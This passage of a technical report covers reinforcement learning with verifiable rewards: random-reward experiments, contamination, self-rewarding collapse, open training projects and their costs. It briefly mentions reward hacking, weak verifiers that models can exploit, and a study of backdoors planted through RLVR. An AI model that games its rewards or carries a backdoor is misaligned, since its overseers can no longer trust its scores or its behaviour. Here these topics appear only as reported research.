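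This could work because gains in reliability at each step compound over a long calculation. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole calculation about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on short calculations raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves about 12% of the long ones. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now do a task that it could not do in practice before. Whether training has added a new ability or only made the model more reliable therefore depends partly on whether one looks at the whole task or the individual steps.

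In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions and report that correct rewards took it past the base model's performance ceiling. But they estimated that ceiling from only 16 attempts, far fewer than the 128 to 4,096 in the studies above.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Wu and colleagues were responding to a strange result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with GRPO and replaced the usual check with increasingly useless ones. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500:

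| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain was already in the model. But among other model families, OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones. Even for Qwen, the effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Rewards other than the correct answer changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

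### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Without clipping, the updates from random rewards would cancel out on average, because GRPO's advantages average zero whatever the responses contain. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.9 when the policy generated it and the clipping margin is 0.2. The upper limit is then 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping cannot block an increase for this token. The lower limit is 0.72, and clipping does block decreases below that. Clipping therefore removes some of the updates that would make a likely token less likely but none that would make it more likely, so random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to do.

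In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, even though the model can't run it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28% of the others. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose above 90%. Just making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Without clipping, training no longer reliably increased the use of code, but scores in those runs varied a lot with the random seed, and some rose by chance.

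Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in 2025, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2% correctly. In the arithmetic experiment, where the model can't have seen the problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

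This is strong evidence that Qwen's MATH-500 scores are inflated, but weaker evidence that recall caused the gain. Random arithmetic is a different kind of task, so habits that help on MATH-500 may not help there. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers can't explain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the model for layers that retrieve memorised answers, but it treats questions that go from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

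The third explanation is that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. Gupta and Joshi summarise the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal and that gains also appear in models other than Qwen. That would count against contamination of Qwen and clipping as complete explanations, but it doesn't explain how random rewards would improve a strong model's score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also notes that in other researchers' experiments, random rewards failed to help consistently or even did harm.

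The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't settle the question. Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the untrained model, while Chen and colleagues measured 64.5% for the same model and benchmark, using different sampling and a more lenient rule for finding the answer. That difference is about 70% of the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought the score back to its level without the template.

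### Rewards without an answer key

If a model already has much of the ability that training brings out, it may be able to supply its own reward. In majority voting, the model attempts a problem several times, and its most common answer is used as the answer key.

Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because most wrong answers don't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly receive a reward of 0. Even when most rewards are correct, training can still reinforce a wrong answer. If all eight attempts are wrong and only two of them agree, six of the eight rewards are correct, but the only answer with a positive advantage is wrong.

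Early gains can still be large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after training on the test's questions without their answers. Contamination may account for part of the gain, since Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete some of those questions from memory.

Training fails in longer runs on larger datasets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct rollouts dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. The policy can earn the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, even a wrong one, because the reward measures only agreement. A stable average can also hide problems that a model can no longer solve. Across three models in one study, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and added the ability to solve 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level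 or rose.

A little outside checking helps a lot. Accepting the majority answer only if it passed a Lean proof check gave three models about the same results as a full answer key, for example an average of 35.40 against 35.56 across nine benchmarks. In another study, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even a poor checker can be useful. A checker that was right in only 25% to 39% of the cases it approved improved results when it was used to adjust the weight of each vote, but made them worse when it was used to discard answers.

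### Transfer to other tasks

Improvement on the training problems carries over only partly to other problems, even within mathematics. Between steps 150 and 450 of the Omni-MATH run, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems, 3.2 points on other problems from the same collection and 1.9 points on MATH-500.

Evidence beyond mathematics is more limited. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. It cautions that these experiments don't establish that the result is general. Yang's comparison favoured imitation, but it measured how many mathematics problems a model could still solve when given many attempts, so the two findings are compatible.

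Training with a bad checker can also damage unrelated skills. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on mathematics with uncorrected reward errors. Anyone who trains a model on mathematics or code for other uses should therefore test it on the intended tasks before and after training.

### What a sound experiment needs

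A new reward or algorithm should first beat random rewards. A 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is no better than what random rewards achieved. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using a format-only reward as a baseline, testing more than one model family, and choosing benchmarks published after the model's training data ended. Wu and colleagues' test with truncated questions is a quick check for contamination, but it may miss problems that a model remembers but can't recite.

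Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained for better reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. For a fair comparison, both models also need enough tokens to finish, and evaluators must use the same rule, whether lenient or strict, to find each model's answer.

Evidence of new abilities should include pass@k as well as pass@1, with a list of the problems the model gained and lost. It should also cover many problems. Each AIME 2025 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so when Chen and colleagues' method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, the difference was three problems. Yang calculates that 128 attempts at each of 4,000 problems would have an 88% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one in DeepScaleR, while the same number of attempts spread over 1,000 problems would have only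 a 49% chance.

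## Who trains with open tools outside the frontier labs

Much of the research described above comes from universities, small companies and independent researchers. Their runs cost anywhere from $0.64, for the hidden-word experiment, to more than a million dollars. Almost all start from a base model that someone else paid to build.

### The first reproductions

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The checker only has to evaluate the expression. The model learned to try combinations and check its own arithmetic. The researchers called the project TinyZero and reported that it cost under $30.

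DeepScaleR, also from Berkeley, followed in February. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 maths problems with answer keys, which raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%. The run took about 3,800 A100 hours and cost roughly $4,500. But DeepSeek had already trained the starting model, a version of Qwen2.5, to imitate R1. The result therefore shows that it can be cheap to improve an existing reasoning model, which is easier than making one from scratch. *Tülu 3*, published two months before R1, had started from Meta's Llama 3.1.

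### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit behind *Tülu 3*, built its next reasoning model from scratch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. Outsiders can trace what the model learned at each stage, which they can't do with Qwen or Llama.

Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About 47 days went to the base model and nine to the later stages. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, and instability wasted at least one of them. After the release in November 2025, Ai2 continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

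The $2.75 million excludes about 4.9 million GPU-hours that Ai2 used on the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data and to find prompts that were too easy for reinforcement learning, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). That is more than three times the GPU-hours in the main budget, although Frontier's AMD chips are older than H100s.

Olmo 3.1 Think is close to Qwen 3 32B overall, with about a sixth as many training tokens:

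| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA, science questions | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Two of Olmo's best results are on maths and following precise instructions, which are easy to check automatically. It does worse on science questions, which depend more on knowledge from pretraining. Programming is also easy to check, but Qwen is ahead there, so training with verifiable rewards can't explain the whole pattern.

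### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 in the same month. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. Prime Intellect trained it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The paper *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes the whole training recipe and links to the environments, which use the verifiers library.

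The checks differ by subject:

- For maths, Math-Verify compares the answer with the key, and a 7-billion-parameter judge rechecks every rejection.
- For programming, each solution runs against up to 15 tests. More than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once, and the trainer left out any rollout whose sandbox failed.
- For logic, programs check 29 kinds of puzzle and game.
- For software engineering, the project's own test suite has to go from failing to passing.

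Each training step used 4,096 rollouts and took about 25 minutes on 480 H200 GPUs. Three quarters of the GPUs generated rollouts and the rest updated the weights. A step would have taken more than twice as long if the servers had waited for unfinished rollouts before loading new weights.

INTELLECT-3 scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's finished version of the same base model, on all six benchmarks in the report. It scored 88.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0% for GLM-4.5-Air, and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5%. Its lead on GPQA was only 1.1 points.

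Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. Beforehand, Prime Intellect trained the model to imitate millions of example solutions, many written by DeepSeek-R1. During reinforcement learning, the AIME 2025 score stayed between roughly 85% and 88%. The scores were still rising when training stopped, so a longer run might have raised them further.

### Open runs in 2026

By 2026, open projects were increasingly training agents that use tools. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to work in a command-line terminal, using rewards based only on tests or measurements of the final result. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 29.6%. It also fixed more software bugs and did better on AIME when it had a terminal, and it kept part of its gain in three harnesses it had not trained in.

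Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another closed model, reviewed them. The review flagged 76.4% for verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer in the starting files. After GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the faulty tasks, the model trained on the repaired set scored 2.3 points higher than with the unrepaired set. Prime Intellect's check that every TMax container started could not have caught either fault.

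Prime Intellect did the GLM-4.5-Air run mentioned earlier mainly to test a length penalty. In the company's chart, the model's score on the evaluation tasks ranged from 39.8% to 55.4% during training and ended at 52.2%.

In a joint project with NVIDIA, Prime Intellect built 2,500 office tasks to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Prime Intellect reports that the model's score on AutomationBench-AA, a test of work across business apps, rose from 34.0% to 57.7%. The training tasks and the test cover similar work, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of task.

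### What the runs cost

Using Ai2's price of $2 per GPU-hour for every run, and assuming eight GPUs per machine, gives a rough comparison:

| Run | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 on office tasks | 128 GB200s, 11 hours | 1,400 | $2,800 |
| TMAX-9B | 64 H100s, 1–2 days | 1,500–3,100 | $3,100–6,100 |
| GLM-4.5-Air on software tasks | 48 H200s, 2 days | 2,300 | $4,600 |
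| Extra training for Olmo 3.1 Think | 224 GPUs, 21 days | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| INTELLECT-3, all stages and trials | 512 H200s, 2 months | about 740,000 | about $1.5 million |

GB200s and H200s usually cost more to rent than H100s, so the figures for them are probably too low. Brown estimates that training GLM-5, a much larger model, for 1,000 steps would take three days on 28 machines and cost about $50,000, or around $3 per GPU-hour.

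Sandboxes for training agents can cost as much as the GPUs. Ivison and colleagues calculate that one TMAX-9B run would have cost about $3,150 on Daytona, a commercial sandbox service. They instead built their own system on a university-style cluster, which saved money but took engineering work. Unreliable sandboxes could also make runs collapse after about 300 steps, while better ones allowed smooth training up to 1,000.

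These figures are all for successful runs, but a team also has to pay for the other attempts it makes while looking for good settings. Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel for one of Olmo's earlier tuning stages, and says that reinforcement learning needs repeated experiments because the theory is less developed.

### Small models for narrow jobs

A company with one repetitive task can train a much smaller model. rLLM-FinQA-4B answers questions about US companies' annual reports by looking up tables and running database queries. Researchers at Berkeley and Snorkel AI, a data company, trained it from Qwen3-4B on eight H100s. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) reports a cost of under $500 per run.

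The model scored 59.7% on Snorkel's finance benchmark, compared with 51.4% for Qwen3-235B, according to rLLM's *Projects*. The model card, which Nishant2414, in *rLLM-FinQA-4B*, reproduces, gives more of the comparison:

| Model | Finance questions | Harder reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 27.9% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4% | 18.9% |
| rLLM-FinQA-4B | 59.7% | 26.6% |
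| GPT-4.1 | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini | 63.8% | 30.4% |

Training more than doubled the small model's score, but two closed models from early 2025 still scored higher. The small model also had an advantage in the comparison with Qwen3-235B because it was trained in the environment that Snorkel uses for the test, while the larger model had to work out how to use the tools during the test.

The reward came from an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, rather than a programmatic check. The judge scored only 50.0% when answering the finance questions itself, lower than the trained model. This is possible because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than finding the answer.

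In Snorkel's internal test, a model trained only on single-table questions scored 66.3%, compared with 61.6% for one also trained on multi-table questions. Basic steps learned on single tables, such as looking at a table before querying it, seem to have carried over to harder questions.

### Ramp's spreadsheet agent

Ramp, a finance software company, has an AI agent that works in spreadsheets. The agent spent 17.8% of its tool calls finding the right data, so Ramp trained a separate model, Fast Ask, to do the searching. *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training* (Geist and Brown, 2026) describes the training.

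Fast Ask starts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Ramp generated artificial workbooks with known answers, then added irrelevant sheets and misleading summaries to make the harder ones difficult to search. The reward was

R = 1.0 × correct + 0.1 × efficient + 0.05 × concise

where "correct" requires an exact match with the key. The two small terms favour a correct answer in five turns over the same answer in ten. If the code also adds them to wrong answers, training favours quick wrong answers over slow ones whenever all eight attempts fail.

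Training took 100 steps and about 26 hours. It raised Fast Ask's accuracy by 10 percentage points, to about 4 points above Claude Opus 4.6. Fast Ask ran about as fast as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the improvement came from giving answers in the right format and wasting fewer turns.

The lead over Opus is less certain than the gain over the base model. Ramp tested all the models with extended reasoning switched off, which suits a fast product but holds back a large general model. The same generator produced the training and test workbooks. If the final comparison used the same 128 examples as the checks during training, a lead of 4 points is about five examples. Still, a narrow test makes sense for Ramp, which needed a model that was fast and accurate on this one job.

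Prime Intellect says that Mixedbread, which makes company documents searchable, trained a search model called Toast 1 in its own harness and on its own data so that customers don't have to send confidential documents to a frontier model's developer.

### Renting the training loop

Ramp and Mixedbread used Lab, a service that Prime Intellect introduced in February 2026, instead of running their own training clusters. The customer supplies an environment and picks an open model, and Prime Intellect provides the GPUs, the sandboxes and a managed copy of prime-rl. Other companies rent out similar infrastructure. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer model on Fireworks' systems, according to the title of Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In an earlier interview with Sequoia Capital, Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect said Composer's training environment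 was the Cursor editor itself.

Hagemann argues that many large companies have engineers who can design a good test of their product but nobody who can debug a GPU cluster. If they rent a hosted service, they can write the reward function themselves while the provider runs the cluster.

How much stays open depends on the layer:

| Layer | With Prime Intellect's hosted training |
|---|---|
| Trainer and environment library | Open source, so a customer can run the same code elsewhere |
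| Starting model | Open weights, but usually without the training data |
| Sandboxes, scheduling and image registry | A paid service that the customer would have to replace |
| Tasks and reward function | Private unless the customer publishes them |
| Trained weights | The customer's property, and usually private |

A customer who leaves can therefore keep the model and the method. Geist and Brown give the public Fast Ask's settings and reward formula, which are enough to try the approach on other data. But outsiders can't check the comparison with Opus without the workbooks and the weights. A rented run can use open tools throughout without giving others a model or data to build on.

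### Measuring adoption

No single number shows how many people train models this way. Prime Intellect has more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Intel Capital is an investor, and the figures cover everything the company sells. TRL's 3 million monthly downloads are hard to interpret for the reasons given earlier, and the other available numbers have gaps too:

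| Figure | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|
| More than 2,500 community environments | How many still run, score correctly or have ever trained a model |
| More than 6,000 Prime Intellect customers | How many only rent GPUs or run finished models |
| 46 training studies in one survey | Any research that isn't about verifier errors |

The number of environments grew about sixfold in the year after October 2025, but Prime Intellect's bounties paid for many of the early ones, so the total is a poor measure of how many people contribute without payment. It would be more informative to count the environments that someone other than the author has used in training.

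Research papers are better evidence of real use, because each one reports a training run. Ivison and colleagues compared their tasks with 12 other open datasets, 11 of them aimed at terminal tasks, and trained a model on each. Most of the datasets date from 2026. Ivison and colleagues say they were the first to openly use several of them for reinforcement learning, so researchers may be producing tasks faster than anyone can test them.

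People also reproduce each other's training runs. One person repeated the training of Qwen3-4B on the FinQA questions, using a single machine with eight A100s, and put the resulting model on Hugging Face. It had 11 downloads in a month, and the copy of the original model had 18. Such low numbers are normal for a reproduction, which is useful mainly for confirming that the recipe works.

The tools depend on few people. Brown said in 2026 that fewer than ten researchers maintained prime-rl, at a company of fewer than 40 people. Because the code is open, others could take over, but they would need time to learn a system that changes every few months.

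### Dependence on Chinese base models

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, some alongside other models. The companies' choices look similar. FinQA, Fast Ask and TMAX all start from Qwen, although INTELLECT-3 starts from GLM.

INTELLECT-3 relied on Chinese models in other ways too. DeepSeek-R1 generated many of the solutions that INTELLECT-3 was trained to imitate, and the team used small Qwen models to estimate how hard each problem was so that it could remove the easy ones. A project can do all its own work openly and still depend on several companies publishing their weights.

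If those companies stopped releasing models, the existing ones would remain available but gradually fall behind. The more immediate problem for researchers is that Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so those studying random rewards had to use truncated questions to infer whether the model had seen the test.

Ai2 trains Olmo 3 RL-Zero with reinforcement learning from the base model, after removing training problems that also appear in the base model's published data. Anyone can search that data to check for overlap. Few other base models allow this, so Olmo is a good choice for experiments on what reinforcement learning adds, even where Qwen would score higher.

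Results can also depend on the base model. Qwen 3 8B, an older model, scored 1.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. After imitation training and the TMAX recipe it reached 6.4%, still far below what the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored before any extra training. Existing sets of example solutions that helped Qwen 3 lowered Qwen 3.5's scores by up to 10 points.

### Tasks that outsiders can't buy

Frontier labs also train on tasks that never become public, including the exclusive environments that prompted Prime Intellect to open its Hub. Exclusive sales keep tasks out of open training and prevent outsiders from checking their tests. They also make the market hard to measure, because public counts leave out environments sold this way.

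Some companies release some environments and tasks for free and sell others. Snorkel AI helped build the FinQA environment and published 50 software tasks as Senior SWE-Bench, and it also sells environments and expert-written data. Free releases help researchers and advertise the paid work, so sellers have little reason to give away their largest or best collections.

Open projects can partly make up for this by generating tasks. Ivison and colleagues repeated their whole process with Qwen3.5-9B in place of the closed models. The 9-billion-parameter model wrote, reviewed and repaired 3,100 tasks, then trained on them. Its score was 27.3%, compared with 29.6% for the full set. Writing a task can be easier than solving it, as with a Sudoku, so a model can generate useful training tasks for itself. Generated tasks are less likely to replace records of how experts do a particular job, which a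 company has to collect or pay for.

### How far the gap has narrowed

Open training has come closest to the frontier on narrow tasks with exact answers. Fast Ask is the clearest example, since a company without a research lab got a model that suited its product better than a leading general-purpose model. TMAX-9B also outscored Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

On broad ability, the starting model matters more than the training that outsiders can add. The TMAX results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show this well:

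| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 15.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 43.6% | 43.9% |

Training added 9.1 points to the 9-billion-parameter model. Switching to the untrained 27-billion-parameter model would have added 23.1 points, and applying the recipe to that model made almost no difference. Alibaba had already trained Qwen 3.6 extensively, and improving on that probably takes harder tasks and more compute.

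INTELLECT-3 is a better result for open training because it beat Z.ai's own finished model, made from the same base. But Z.ai had released that model months earlier, before some of the data and methods Prime Intellect used were available. So outsiders have shown they can match a strong developer's later training stages after a delay. Among the projects here, only Ai2 also built the base model, and that took most of its budget.

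Training runs also differ in length. Brown reports that prime-rl is stable for thousands of steps and that reliable runs of 10,000 steps are still a goal. Frontier labs rarely publish such details, so outsiders can compare finished models but not training methods.

### What wide access means for safety

Open tools let people outside the frontier labs study how training goes wrong. Helff and colleagues could compare Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 because Ai2 had published both. EleutherAI reported difficulty producing reward hacking, a negative result that a company selling models has less reason to publish. *Shallow Beliefs* used an environment that others can run to test Anthropic's finding about reward hacking.

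Most of this research uses small models, and a failure that appears in a 1-billion-parameter model after 100 steps may look different in a frontier model or not occur at all. Outsiders can't inspect the private environments in which the strongest models train, so they depend on those developers to report what happens there. Wide access also lets people use the same tools to train harmful behaviour, as Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR*.
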